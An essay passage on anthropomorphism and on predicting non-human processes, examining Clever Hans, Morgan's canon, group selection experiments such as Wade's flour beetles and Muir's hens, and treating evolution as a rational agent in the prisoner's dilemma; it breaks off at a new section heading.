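A person is most likely to imagine a mind in something when it behaves unexpectedly and she badly wants to know what it will do next. Neither condition has much to do with whether the thing actually has a humanlike mind. She may have no better model of it than her own mind, but needing a model doesn't make her mind a good one.

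### Whether knowing better helps

Knowing that something isn't human doesn't reliably stop people from treating it as human. Reinecke's *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist* describes a study in which 67% of participants attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. In another study, reading transcripts led people to anthropomorphise a language model more, even though they had been told that it wrote them. Some of these people may have decided after some thought that a language model could be conscious, so the studies don't show that they were acting against their own judgement.

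Brain scans provide some evidence that people who attribute minds to objects are not just using a figure of speech. Waytz and colleagues scanned 23 people while they rated how far gadgets had minds of their own. Gadgets that behaved unpredictably produced more activity in a region that people also use to think about other people's minds, especially the minds of people like themselves. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the region has several other functions, including processing rewards.

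Learning how a thing works seems to reduce anthropomorphism more than knowing that it isn't human. Young children anthropomorphise animals freely, and according to Waytz and colleagues they do so less as they learn about animals from experience or from their culture. Waytz and colleagues also expect that people who need to predict something will move away from human explanations if they have a better one. A driver whose car won't start on cold mornings may call it stubborn, while a mechanic who also needs to predict it thinks about the battery. The driver knows that cars have no will, but he can't use that to predict whether his car will start tomorrow.

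Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal (2015), in *The mind behind anthropomorphic thinking*, attribute people's judgements about animal minds to a mixture of automatic and reflective processes. This would explain why the mechanic may also swear at the car, since his first impression persists even though he doesn't base his prediction on it.

### Clever Hans and Morgan's canon

The human explanation is obviously wrong for triangles and cars. Animals are a harder test because they do have minds, and people have argued for more than a century about how much those minds resemble human ones.

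In 1904, crowds in Berlin watched a horse called Clever Hans do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with his hoof. A committee that included a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions whose answers they didn't know, and Hans got nearly all of them wrong. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst worked out that Hans started tapping when questioners bent forward slightly to watch his hoof, and stopped when they raised their heads very slightly at the right number. Pfungst made these movements himself even when he was trying not to.

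A person who gets sums right has usually done the sums, so the spectators assumed that Hans had done them too. His real skill was noticing movements that the questioners did not know they were making. Nobody thought to look for this skill because no person would answer a sum that way.

In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had already proposed a rule against such mistakes. Morgan's canon forbids explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Morgan had watched his terrier, Tony, learn to open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Tony used to put his head through the railings in various places to look at the road, and one day he happened to lift the latch. He took about three weeks to learn to go straight to the right spot. A visitor who had not seen him learn might have supposed that he understood latches.

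The canon is stronger than it may look. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2026), in *Ockham’s Razor*, distinguishes between staying silent about a higher faculty and denying that the animal has it, and he reads Morgan as recommending denial. Silence is easy to defend. If *A* is "Tony learned by accident" and *B* is "Tony understands latches", then

P(*A*) ≥ P(*A* and *B*)

whatever the evidence, because *A* is true in every case where both are. But this doesn't show that "*A* and not *B*" is more probable than "*A* and *B*". A dog could learn a trick by accident and come to understand it later. Morgan therefore needed a separate argument for denial, and he thought that Darwin's theory of natural selection provided one.

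### Anthropodenial and common ancestry

The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that scientists who followed this kind of rule were making the opposite mistake, which he called "anthropodenial", the refusal to see humanlike traits in animals that have them. For example, humans and chimpanzees both comfort their young, and humans do it because they feel empathy. If chimpanzees feel empathy too, both species could have inherited it from their common ancestor without any change since. If chimpanzees don't, either humans gained it or chimpanzees lost it. De Waal concluded that the humanlike explanation is simpler and therefore more probable.

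Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, agrees that assuming chimpanzees share a human trait is simpler, in that it requires fewer evolutionary changes. But he argues that the trait's presence in humans only raises the probability that chimpanzees have it, and may not make that likely.

A small calculation shows the difference. Let *h* be the probability that the common ancestor had empathy, given that humans have it. Let *a* be the probability that chimpanzees have it if the ancestor did, and *b* the probability that they have it if the ancestor did not. If the two lineages evolved independently after they separated, then

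P(chimpanzees have it, given that humans do) = *ah* + *b*(1 − *h*)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that someone who ignores the human case gives the ancestor a 10% chance (*h*) of having had empathy, and that each lineage has a 90% chance of keeping a trait the ancestor had and a 10% chance of acquiring one it lacked. She would then give chimpanzees an 18% chance of empathy. Taking the human case into account raises *h* to 50% and almost triples her estimate for chimpanzees, but only to 50%. Seeing chimpanzees comfort their young would raise that estimate further.

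The formula also shows why the argument weakens for distant relatives. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago. Both lineages have changed so much since then that octopuses are about as likely to have a trait now whether or not that ancestor had it. So *a* and *b* are nearly equal, and the human case barely affects the estimate.

Evidence from more species can help to reconstruct an ancestor and to correct a wrong guess about what a trait is for. For example, the ancestors of mammals probably had flexible joints between their skull bones before live birth evolved, though an engineer might suppose that young mammals have these joints to make birth easier. The National Humanities Center's *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin’s Origin* (2010) points out that birds and reptiles also have the joints, without live birth.

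Researchers can also test an animal's abilities directly instead of relying on the human case. In experiments by Alicia Melis and colleagues in 2006, people removed food if they saw or heard a chimpanzee reaching for it, and the chimpanzees learned to reach for it without being detected. The chimpanzees may have understood what the experimenters could see and hear, or they may have learned separate rules about how people behave. Sober suggests checking whether hiding and keeping quiet are correlated. If one belief about what the experimenter notices produces both behaviors, a chimpanzee that hides should also be more likely to keep quiet. If separate rules produce them, the two behaviors should be independent in any given situation.

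### Generalising from one mind

De Waal's argument resembles an older one about other people. John Stuart Mill asked in 1865 how he could know that anyone else had feelings. In his own case, he observes three things in order: something happens to his body, he has a feeling, and he behaves in a certain way. When another man burns his hand and cries out, Mill can observe only the burn and the cry. He infers that the man feels pain because, in his own case, pain always comes between the burn and the cry.

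The usual objection is that Mill generalises from a single case. Although he has felt pain thousands of times, every pain was his own. He is like a man in a warehouse full of closed boxes who may open only one. However often he looks inside it, he can't learn whether the others contain the same thing.

Yet generalising from one case is sometimes sound, as Mill himself had noted in *A System of Logic* (1843). A chemist who carefully examines one sample of a new substance can say how the substance behaves everywhere. By contrast, Mill thought that one reliable witness to a grey crow should outweigh countless sightings of black ones. He left open the question of why one instance is enough in some cases when thousands are too few in others.

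Part of the answer is that the chemist has good reason to think samples of a pure substance are alike in the properties he measured. The man in the warehouse would have the same kind of reason if he learned that one machine had filled every box. The genetic argument for a shared design gives us a similar reason to think human minds are alike. Mill's inference to another man's pain is therefore much better than its critics allow, although he could not have given this defence in 1865. The defence doesn't extend to a triangle that moves like a bully, because the triangle doesn't share that design.

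### Bats

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that there are limits to what anyone can learn from their own case. Most bats find their way by making high-pitched calls and listening to the echoes. Nagel said that a person who imagines having webbed arms, catching insects in her mouth and hanging upside down in an attic learns only what it would be like for *her* to live as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. He thought that she could not learn that from any amount of physical information about bats either.

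Even if Nagel is right, people can still predict bats fairly well. Biologists know that a bat will call faster and faster as it closes in on an insect, and that it will often chase a pebble tossed into the air, since a small flying object returns much the same echo whether or not it is edible. They can predict this mistake from what they know about echoes, while a person who imagined herself hunting moths by eye would probably not expect to be fooled by a pebble.

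Knowing what an experience is like doesn't guarantee good predictions either. The shoppers who favoured the stockings on the right knew what it was like to choose a pair, but most of them denied that the position had affected them. Yudkowsky's argument is about predicting what something will do, so it doesn't depend on whether evolution or an AI system has any experience. The biologist's success with bats also shows that someone without a humanlike model of a thing can still make predictions about it by studying how it works.

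### Three reasons to expect similarity

Someone who wants to use her own mind as a model of something else needs a causal reason to expect a match, and she has to check that the reason applies to the particular thing she wants to predict. The three main reasons are common descent, convergence and imitation.

Common descent can preserve similarities in great detail, including useless ones. People get goose bumps when they are cold, although they no longer have enough fur for this to keep them warm. Someone reasoning about how a nearly hairless animal should deal with the cold would not predict this, but someone who had watched a cold cat fluff up its fur might. Relatives can share mistakes and odd habits in the same way. The similarity fades as lineages diverge, and it may be missing in any trait that has changed since they split.

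Convergence happens when similar pressures produce similar results in unrelated things. Sharks are fish, and dolphins descend from land mammals, but both have streamlined bodies because they have to move quickly through water. Behaviour can converge too. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton reported in 2001 that scrub jays which had been watched while hiding food later moved it to new places when alone. They did this only if they had stolen food from other jays themselves. This looks very much like the way a human thief suspects others of stealing, although other researchers have proposed simpler explanations. The last common ancestor of jays and humans lived more than 300 million years ago.

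Things shaped by the same pressure become alike only in the ways that pressure requires. Sharks swim by moving their tails from side to side and dolphins by moving theirs up and down, because either motion works. Likewise, Deep Blue could choose a move that Kasparov might have played, without sharing his nervousness.

One thing may resemble another because it imitates it or because someone built it as a copy. A parrot that has often heard its owner say "good night" when the lights go out may start saying it then too, and the owner can predict this by asking what he would say himself. But this doesn't show that the parrot is wishing him well. Copying gives a reason to expect similarity in whatever was copied. How much else is similar depends on how the copying works, and this is an especially difficult question for language models because they learn from human writing.

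If none of these reasons applies, a person learns nothing about the thing by asking what she would do in its place, even if she has a vivid sense of what it wants.

Natural selection shares no ancestor with the human mind and does not copy it. A biologist who predicts its results by asking what he would choose can therefore justify the analogy only by convergence. He has to show that, in the case he is considering, reproductive success favours the outcome he would choose.

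## Group selection and the beetle experiments

In his 1962 book *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour*, the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that many animals have fewer young than they could, which stops them from eating all their food. For example, red grouse on the Scottish moors divide the heather into territories every autumn, and birds that fail to get a territory don't breed. Wynne-Edwards thought this kept the number of grouse in line with the supply of heather. The Chicago ecologist Warder Allee and other biologists of the time also explained behaviour by its benefits to a whole population.

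A grouse that doesn't breed leaves no descendants, so Wynne-Edwards had to explain how natural selection could produce such behaviour. He appealed to *group selection*, in which a trait becomes more or less common because some groups survive or multiply better than others. A population that ate all its food would die out, and a more careful population would send colonists into the empty land.

Yudkowsky uses this explanation as his main example of someone predicting evolution by consulting his own mind. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, on the site Read the Sequences, he imagines a person who builds a toy ecosystem as a hobby. If the foxes eat all the rabbits and then starve, the builder will probably make the foxes breed less. Yudkowsky thinks the biologists wanted the same fix, then looked for a reason why natural selection would produce it. Whether his criticism is fair depends partly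 on how good their reason was.

### Why restraint loses within a group

Suppose that some of the foxes on a hill carry a gene that makes them have fewer cubs than they could feed.

1. The restrained foxes leave some rabbits uneaten.
2. Any fox on the hill can catch those rabbits, whether or not it carries the gene.
3. The unrestrained foxes therefore eat as well as the restrained ones, and they have more cubs.
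4. The gene makes up a smaller share of the next generation, and the same thing happens in each generation after that.

Having few young isn't always restraint in this sense. If a bird leaves more surviving offspring from four big eggs than from eight small ones, selection between individuals will produce the smaller clutch. The ornithologist David Lack explained clutch sizes this way. Similarly, a grouse without a territory may do better to wait for a vacancy than to nest where its chicks would starve.

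A gene for real restraint can spread only if its benefits go mainly to animals that carry it. This can happen when the animals live in separate groups and carriers tend to live with other carriers. As an example with invented numbers, take two valleys of 100 foxes each, and suppose for simplicity that every cub has one parent and takes after it. Let

- *C* be the cost of restraint, the number of cubs that a restrained fox gives up,
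- *B* be the benefit, the number of extra cubs that one fox's restraint allows the foxes in its valley to raise between them, and
- *x* be the proportion of foxes in a valley that are restrained.

An unrestrained fox then raises 1 + *Bx* cubs and a restrained one raises 1 + *Bx* − *C*. If *C* is 0.25 and *B* is 2, the next generation looks like this:

| | Restrained foxes | Their cubs | Cubs of the other foxes | Restrained share of cubs |
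|---|---|---|---|---|
| First valley | 80 of 100 | 188 | 52 | 78% |
| Second valley | 20 of 100 | 23 | 112 | 17% |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 211 | 164 | 56% |

Restraint becomes less common in each valley, from 80% to 78% in the first and from 20% to 17% in the second. It still becomes more common overall, from 50% to 56%, because the first valley produces 240 cubs and the second only 135.

The general condition for restraint to gain overall is

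F_ST > *C*/*B*

F_ST measures how much the groups differ in their proportions of restrained animals. It is 0 if every group has the same proportion, and 1 if each group consists entirely of one type. It also equals the average relatedness between an animal and those that benefit from its restraint. Relatedness means how much more likely the beneficiaries are to carry the gene for restraint than animals picked at random from the whole population. Benefits that go to a random sample of the population don't change the gene's frequency, so only a fraction F_ST of the benefit helps the gene. The gene spreads if that fraction of the benefit exceeds what the animal loses by its restraint.

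With two groups of equal size, F_ST is the variance of *x* between the groups divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion of restrained animals overall. For the two valleys this gives 0.3² / (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.36, well above the *C*/*B* of 0.125. If the valleys were more alike, with 60 restrained foxes in one and 40 in the other, F_ST would be only 0.04. The restrained foxes would then produce about 48% of the cubs, so their overall share would fall.

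Even in the favourable case, the gain doesn't last by itself. If the valleys stay apart, restraint declines in both until it is gone. New groups that differ from each other have to keep forming, and migration reduces those differences by mixing the groups. Sterelny makes the same point about rabbits in *Return of the group*. Fast-breeding rabbits that arrive in a restrained group or arise within it benefit from the others' restraint without limiting their own breeding. Groups also turn over much more slowly than individuals do, so selection between groups happens less often.

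Yudkowsky cites a simulation in which altruism survives only under narrow conditions. Altruism lowers an animal's fitness by 3%, groups made up entirely of altruists do twice as well as entirely selfish ones, each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace 20% of the animals that die. With these settings, altruists and selfish animals both persist. If the groups have 50 members instead, or altruism lowers fitness by 6%, selfish animals take over completely. When altruism lowers fitness by more than 10%, it survives only in groups of about five.

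### Maynard Smith and Williams

In 1964 the biologist John Maynard Smith published a well-known model of this kind, about imaginary mice that live in haystacks. A single fertilised female founds the colony in each haystack, her descendants breed there for several generations, and then all the mice mix and found new colonies. Maynard Smith assumed that whenever a haystack contained both altruistic and selfish mice, the altruists would be gone by the time the mice left. Altruism could then survive only in haystacks that started with no selfish mice. Later critics objected that this assumption gave selfishness the largest possible advantage.

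George Williams made the broader case in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). He spent four chapters defending the view that "group-related adaptations do not, in fact, exist" (quoted in Wilson, 2017, *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection*). Williams pointed out that something can benefit a group without having evolved for that purpose. A herd of deer may escape from wolves because each deer is fast, and each deer is fast because slow deer get eaten. The herd's speed is then a by-product, and explaining it doesn't require selection between herds.

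Williams's rule was to explain a trait by selection at the lowest level that could account for it. This resembles Morgan's canon and has a similar weakness. Selection between groups may have helped produce a trait even if selection between individuals could have produced it alone.

The critics didn't prove that group selection was impossible, and Sterelny says nobody claimed it was. According to *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, it works best when groups are small, consist of close relatives, rarely exchange members, and leave no survivors when they fail. Most biologists think this combination is rare in nature. Wynne-Edwards's explanation therefore relied on a real mechanism, but he hadn't shown that it was strong enough to make grouse give up breeding.

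### Wade's experiment

Ten years after Williams's book, the biologist Michael Wade created the conditions for group selection in a laboratory. *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976) reports his experiment with red flour beetles, small insects that live in flour and stored grain. Each treatment had 48 populations, each starting with 16 adults. Every 37 days Wade counted the adults and started a new set of populations.

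In one treatment (the high lines) he took the founders from the populations with the most adults, and in another (the low lines) from the populations with the fewest. In the controls, each population supplied the founders for its own successor, so no population could spread at the expense of another.

The control populations shrank from over 200 adults to about 50 over nine rounds. Wade attributed this to selection between individuals. A beetle that eats other beetles' eggs gets a meal and removes some of its offspring's competitors, so egg-eating can spread within a population even though it makes the population smaller.

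Group selection also had a large effect. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds the high lines averaged 178 adults and the low lines 20. The high lines were slightly smaller than the controls had been at the start, so choosing the fullest populations mainly prevented the collapse that happened in the controls.

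The high lines are better evidence for group selection than the low ones, because in the high lines group selection had to work against selection between individuals. Beetles in the high lines also showed something close to the restraint Wynne-Edwards had in mind. Goldsby and colleagues report that beetles ate fewer of each other's young when Wade's method favoured large populations.

### What the low lines evolved

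Popular retellings concentrate on the low lines. In Yudkowsky's version, Wade selected for small populations and the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae". Yudkowsky adds that it is obvious in retrospect that this would happen and that such selection would not favour individuals who restrained their own breeding.

On average, Wade's low lines did as well as the controls or better on every trait he measured that should affect population size, including cannibalism, even though they had far fewer adults. He found an explanation when he looked at the low populations one by one. They had become small in different ways. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, some took longer to develop, and some were less fertile. Five of the nine traits varied significantly between the low populations.

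The detail about females seems to be a mistake. A forum user later checked the paper and found no mention of it. He noted that Wade had measured the sex ratio, which should have differed between populations if beetles in some of them had been eating mostly females.

The emphasis on adults may also be misplaced. *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* (Baer, Travis and Higgins, 2000) cites studies from 1979 and 1980 which found that population size in flour beetles evolves through larvae eating eggs. Cannibalism itself is well supported, and Goldsby and colleagues report that it was more common when Wade's method favoured small populations.

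The low fertility fits poorly with Yudkowsky's version, because it is roughly what Wynne-Edwards would have predicted, and Yudkowsky presents it as the one outcome that group selection would not produce. But it may not have been an adaptation. Sixteen founders from a single population are likely to be related after a few rounds, and inbreeding often reduces fertility. For this reason, Baer and colleagues designed their own experiment to limit inbreeding.

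The slow development illustrates Yudkowsky's lesson better than the cannibalism does. Wade counted only the adults on day 37, so larvae and pupae didn't count. A population could lower its count by developing slowly, without having fewer beetles. A person asked how beetles might keep their numbers down would be unlikely to think of this, because she would be thinking about beetles and food rather than how Wade counted.

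The experiments still support part of the lesson. They selected for a small number of adults, many changes could meet that criterion, and a human idea of good management did not determine which of them evolved. But the experiments don't show that evolution avoids the outcome a person would choose, and some populations may have come fairly close to it.

The experiment also tests Wynne-Edwards's theory only indirectly. He thought restrained groups would spread because they preserved their food supply and sent out more colonists. Wade's low lines spread because he chose them for being small, and he gave them fresh flour each time. The high lines, which founded new populations because they had produced more beetles, are in some ways closer to the theory.

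In *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, a discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one commenter argues that the low lines prove the group selectionists right, because a population that stays small won't exhaust its food, whatever keeps it small. Another replies that the original claim concerned genes that harm the individual and help the group. The reply is correct about the cannibals, since a beetle that eats eggs isn't making a sacrifice, but it doesn't address the beetles that had fewer young.

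### Why the error is hard to notice

Yudkowsky thinks the biologists overlooked cannibalism for the same reason as the tribe in his food-shortage example. People think first of options they would rank highly, such as restraint in breeding, and most of the others never occur to them. Natural selection doesn't go through options in this order. *Anthropomorphic Optimism* points out that a mutation for eating other animals' young is probably about as simple as one for having fewer of one's own, so each is about as likely to appear. Whether either mutation then spreads depends on how many copies it leaves.

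Yudkowsky thinks the order in which people consider ideas matters a great deal, because most of the work of finding the right answer is singling it out from a huge number of possibilities. Suppose a population could avoid starvation in a thousand ways. A biologist who investigates restraint has already set aside the other 999. If he picked restraint because it appealed to him, he may later gather sound evidence about it and still never compare it with anything else.

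He can then easily find reasons for his choice. Yudkowsky suggests that humans evolved to argue that whatever they want also serves other people's goals. In his example, someone who wanted his rival Uglak dead had to persuade the tribe that killing Uglak was good for everyone. People argue more convincingly for things they believe, so those who sincerely believed their arguments did better. A biologist with the same instinct would sincerely come to think that restraint increases a fox's reproductive success.

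Such arguments can persuade the members of a tribe to act differently, but they can't affect which foxes leave more cubs. Yudkowsky calls the result optimism, by which he means that a person ranks the possible outcomes by her own preferences, picks one near the top, and treats it as a prediction.

He offers no evidence for this history of human argument, which is itself a guess about what natural selection would favour. The rest of the account doesn't depend on this history, because people can find signs of what they hope for, as a farmer hoping for rain might in the clouds, without any special instinct for politics.

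Yudkowsky's own retelling shows how hard it is to avoid settling on one outcome and finding it obvious. He knew the danger, but he still reported only cannibalism, which illustrated his point most vividly. He left out Wade's other findings, that some populations developed slowly or had fewer young.

### Did the early authors reason from human wishes?

Yudkowsky says the group selectionists began with a beautiful picture of nature in harmony. He quotes none of them to support this, and says he has forgotten which species the dispute was about.

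The description fits Allee fairly well. He was a Quaker and a pacifist who hoped to show that cooperation was as fundamental in nature as competition. John Tooby, who worked out much of the genetic argument for a shared human design, also thinks group selection appeals to people for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In *On The False Allure of Group Selection* (2023), he calls such thinking "highly attractive to our evolved intuitions" and says small mistakes are therefore enough to spread it. But he agrees with today's group selectionists that biologists should examine every hypothesis without prejudice.

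Wynne-Edwards is a harder case because he argued openly from human behaviour. He compared animals to fishing fleets, which ruin their own catch unless they agree to limit it. He also drew on the work of Alexander Carr-Saunders, who had argued in 1922 that hunter-gatherers kept their numbers down by customs such as abstinence and infanticide. Yudkowsky objects to this kind of analogy, because grouse can't make agreements as fishing fleets can. But Wynne-Edwards's readers could see the comparison and object to it.

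Wynne-Edwards's book also discusses cannibalism as one of the ways animal populations limit their numbers. If Yudkowsky were right about why the group selectionists missed cannibalism, Wynne-Edwards should not have thought of it. He seems to have made the simpler mistake of looking for anything that kept a population in balance with its food and assuming it had evolved for that purpose, without checking whether individuals that behaved differently would have more young.

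A biologist could make that mistake without drawing on his own wishes. Baer and colleagues note that Sewall Wright showed mathematically in 1945 that selection between groups can favour a trait that selection within groups works against. A biologist who knew this might still not check whether it happens in grouse. The episode is therefore weaker evidence about the psychology of prediction than Yudkowsky takes it to be, and better evidence that a plausible reason for evolution to do something is worth little until someone has done the calculation.

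### The revival of group selection

Group selection later returned in a different form, mostly through the work of David Sloan Wilson. Biologists now usually call it multilevel selection, because it adds up the effects of selection within and between groups. Many consider it mathematically equivalent to kin selection, the theory that explains altruism by the genes that relatives share. The condition F_ST > *C*/*B* can be derived from either theory. Yudkowsky accepts this version, and writes that anyone who ignores population structure will get the mathematics wrong.

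On ProSocial World, Wilson describes his favourite experiment, in which the animal breeder William Muir tried to increase hens' egg production in two ways. One was to breed from the best layer in each cage, and the other was to breed from all the hens in the best cages. Production fell under the first method, though it sounds more efficient because even a good cage may contain some poor layers. The best layer in a cage was often the one that stopped the others from laying, and after six generations the hens were attacking and killing each other. The second method produced peaceful hens and raised production by 160%.

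Here selection between groups led to the result a person would like, while selection between individuals led to the horrible one. Individual selection favoured hens that laid more eggs than their neighbours, and pecking the neighbours can help a hen do that. The result is most likely to surprise someone who expects breeding from the best layers to produce more eggs, because she thinks of laying as something each hen does on her own.

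The hens in each cage were sisters. Critics have said that this makes the study an experiment on kin selection. Wilson answers that the cages held sisters under both methods, so kinship can't explain the difference between them. Kinship does make the cages differ more from each other, which raises F_ST and is one reason group selection could be so strong there.

Other experiments have produced similar surprises. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) reports that selecting individual plants for large leaves led to plants with smaller leaves, and that selecting individual beetles for leaving their population led to beetles that left less often. In both cases the trait depended partly on an individual's neighbours.

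Such effects also help explain why group selection in the laboratory has often been stronger than the early models predicted. Those models assumed that each gene has a simple, separate effect, so that groups with similar genes behave alike. Wilson and William Swenson tested a more complicated system by growing plants in pots of sterile soil, adding to each pot six grams of living soil from a single well-mixed batch. The pots began with almost identical microbes, but some soon grew a mat of algae and others didn't. They started each new round with soil from under the largest plants in one set of pots and the smallest plants in the other, and the two sets grew increasingly different. Groups that start out nearly the same can therefore become different enough for selection to act on them.

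Wilson reports that a 1997 review by Charles Goodnight and Lori Stevens found that group selection worked in every laboratory experiment. Baer and colleagues soon found an exception. They kept least killifish, a small fish, in eight lines of four tanks each. Every six weeks they bred from the two fullest tanks in some lines and from the two emptiest in others. After six rounds, the lines selected for large populations averaged about 160 fish per tank and those selected for small ones about 143, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. In every round, the researchers had mixed the fish from the two chosen tanks, which makes groups more alike. They suggest that this kind of selection may work only when populations are very small or exchange few members.

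*Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, by Marín, Clark and colleagues, including Wade, collects 280 studies, 100 of them done in the field rather than the laboratory. It counts all 280 as support for multilevel selection, but only in the sense that each measured selection at more than one level. In some of them, the group turned out not to matter. The review shows that researchers regularly study selection between groups, but leaves open how often it is strong enough to overcome selection within them.

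Conflict between the sexes is one case where selection within groups and selection between groups clearly favor different behavior. Male water striders, insects that skate on the surface of ponds, can gain more matings than rivals in the same pool by harassing females, but the harassed females lay fewer eggs. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* (Eldakar and Gallup, 2011) compared laboratory pools with more and less aggressive males for three weeks. The pools with less aggressive males produced about three times as many adults.

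Restraint in breeding also exists in nature, although seldom as Wynne-Edwards imagined it. Worker honeybees can lay eggs that develop into males, but very few do. Other workers find and eat most of these eggs, so a worker gains little by laying. Yudkowsky grants that enforcement of this kind "change[s] the game entirely". A beekeeper who asked himself how to stop ten thousand workers from breeding might well think of a rule against it, and the hive does have something like one, but he would be less likely to guess that the bees enforce it by eating each other's eggs.

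## When evolution can be treated as a rational agent

Biologists often predict evolution by asking what a rational agent would do if it wanted only to reproduce, rather than what they would want themselves. This method often predicts well. For example, a jewel wasp lays her eggs inside the pupae of flies. Her sons mate with the females that hatch beside them and die soon afterwards, while the females fly off to find new pupae. Biologists can use the method to predict what share of her eggs will be sons.

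A rational agent who wanted as many grandchildren as possible would first ask who else had laid eggs in the pupa. If nobody had, a few sons could fertilise all her daughters, and any more would only compete with their brothers. If other wasps had laid there too, her sons could also mate with those wasps' daughters, so she should produce more of them. The biologist William Hamilton calculated in 1967 that when *n* mothers share a site, the best proportion of sons is

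(*n* − 1) / 2*n*

This gives 25% sons for two mothers and 45% for ten. For a lone mother it gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise the daughters. Jewel wasps follow the pattern fairly closely. A lone female lays mostly daughters, and females lay a larger share of sons when more of them use the same pupa.

### The heuristic of personification

Elliott Sober, the philosopher who examined Morgan's canon, named this method the *heuristic of personification* in his 1998 chapter *Three Differences between Deliberation and Evolution*. According to this heuristic, if natural selection controls which of several traits evolves, the trait that evolves will be the one a rational agent would choose from the same list if she wanted to maximise fitness. For most purposes, fitness means the number of surviving offspring.

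The heuristic keeps a human chooser's consistency in picking whatever best serves her goals, but replaces the goals. This differs from asking what one would want oneself, since a woman who imagined being the wasp might like to have some sons and some daughters. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend much the same heuristic for thinking about an AI that cares only about some objective X.

The predictor still has to think of the options herself, and she could miss one such as the slow development of Wade's beetles.

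She also has to choose the right agent. In a reply to the philosopher Samir Okasha, the evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner (2019) says that anyone who models a trait as the best choice has to specify who is choosing and what the goal is, and that it matters whether the agent is an individual or its group when their interests differ. Wynne-Edwards's mistake about red grouse can be described as treating the population as the agent instead of the individual bird. A population that wanted to preserve its heather might limit the number of nests, but a grouse that wanted descendants would nest wherever it could raise chicks.

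### The prisoner's dilemma

Sober argued that the heuristic can fail even when the predictor has the right agent and the right goal. His counterexample is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players meet once and each either cooperates or defects. Cooperating costs a player *c* offspring and gives the partner *b*. Suppose that *b* is 3, *c* is 1, and every animal has one offspring to start with. A player then has this many offspring:

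| | Partner defects | Partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Player defects | 1 | 4 |
| Player cooperates | 0 | 3 |

A player who defects has one more offspring, whatever the partner does. A rational agent who follows the *dominance principle* takes any option that is better whatever the other player does, and so defects. Two such agents get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

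What selection favours depends on who meets whom. Let P(C|C) be the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates, and P(C|D) the probability that a defector's partner does. On average, cooperators have 3 × P(C|C) offspring and defectors have 1 + 3 × P(C|D). Cooperation therefore spreads if

P(C|C) − P(C|D) > *c*/*b*

With these numbers, the difference has to exceed 1/3. (The condition for group selection, F_ST > *C*/*B*, has the same form.)

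Suppose that half of the animals cooperate. If they pair up at random, every animal has a 50% chance of meeting a cooperator, so the difference between P(C|C) and P(C|D) is zero. Cooperators average 1.5 offspring and defectors 2.5, so cooperation declines. Now suppose that animals tend to meet their own type, so that P(C|C) is 0.75 and P(C|D) is 0.25. The difference is now 0.5, which could happen if animals played with their full siblings. Cooperators then average 2.25 offspring and defectors 1.75, so cooperation spreads.

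The agent who follows the dominance principle defects in both populations, because she considers only the payoff table, which is the same in each. Her choice correctly predicts the first population but not the second.

### Changing how the agent reasons

The philosopher Brian Skyrms had already identified the source of this mismatch in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), which compared evolution with two theories of rational choice. In Leonard Savage's theory, an agent weighs each possible state of the world by a probability that doesn't depend on what she does. In Richard Jeffrey's, she weighs each possible result of an act by its probability given that she performs the act. Savage's formula gives the correct fitness when animals pair at random, and Jeffrey's gives it when they don't (Skyrms 2002, *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*).

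Skyrms showed that selection may favour a strictly dominated strategy, one that does worse than some alternative against every possible partner. He also considered perfect correlation, where each animal meets only its own type. Selection must then favour the strategy that does best against itself, if there is one.

In 2011 the philosopher Johannes Martens used Jeffrey's theory to defend the heuristic against Sober. In the second population, an agent who reasons as Jeffrey describes assigns a probability of 0.75 to her partner cooperating if she cooperates and 0.25 if she defects. She expects 2.25 offspring from cooperating and 1.75 from defecting, so she cooperates. In the first population she can infer nothing about her partner from her own choice, so she defects. Martens concluded that the heuristic predicts correctly in every relevant situation where cooperation can evolve.

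Sober partly anticipated this reply. He noted that some decision theories reject the dominance principle, and he claimed only that the dilemma refutes the heuristic if the principle is correct. So he and Martens agree about what selection does but disagree about what a rational agent would do.

Many people would not think they reason like Martens's agent. She cooperates because doing so is a sign that her partner is cooperative, not because she believes it will make her partner cooperate, since the partner has already inherited one behaviour or the other. The students who agreed to wear a sandwich board also treated their own choice as evidence of what others would do, which was fairly sensible, but they presumably didn't agree in order to obtain that evidence.

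In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that the same genes might cause both a liking for cigarettes and lung cancer. If he had been right, giving up smoking would not have protected anyone. But non-smokers would still have lived longer, so an agent who chose by comparing the life expectancies of smokers and non-smokers would have given up. Some philosophers think such reasoning is a mistake, while others defend it in at least some cases, such as a prisoner's dilemma played against one's own twin.

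Cooperators meet other cooperators more often in the second population, so a gene for cooperation leaves more copies. This process of selection becomes strange only when someone describes it as one animal's decision.

A biologist who already has the population model also doesn't need the retelling to make predictions. The agent can't choose without P(C|C) and P(C|D), which the biologist can learn only by studying how the animals live. The agent then does the same calculation as the model, so their answers must agree. Imagining the agent may still help the biologist find or explain a result, as it does with the wasps.

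### Changing what the agent wants

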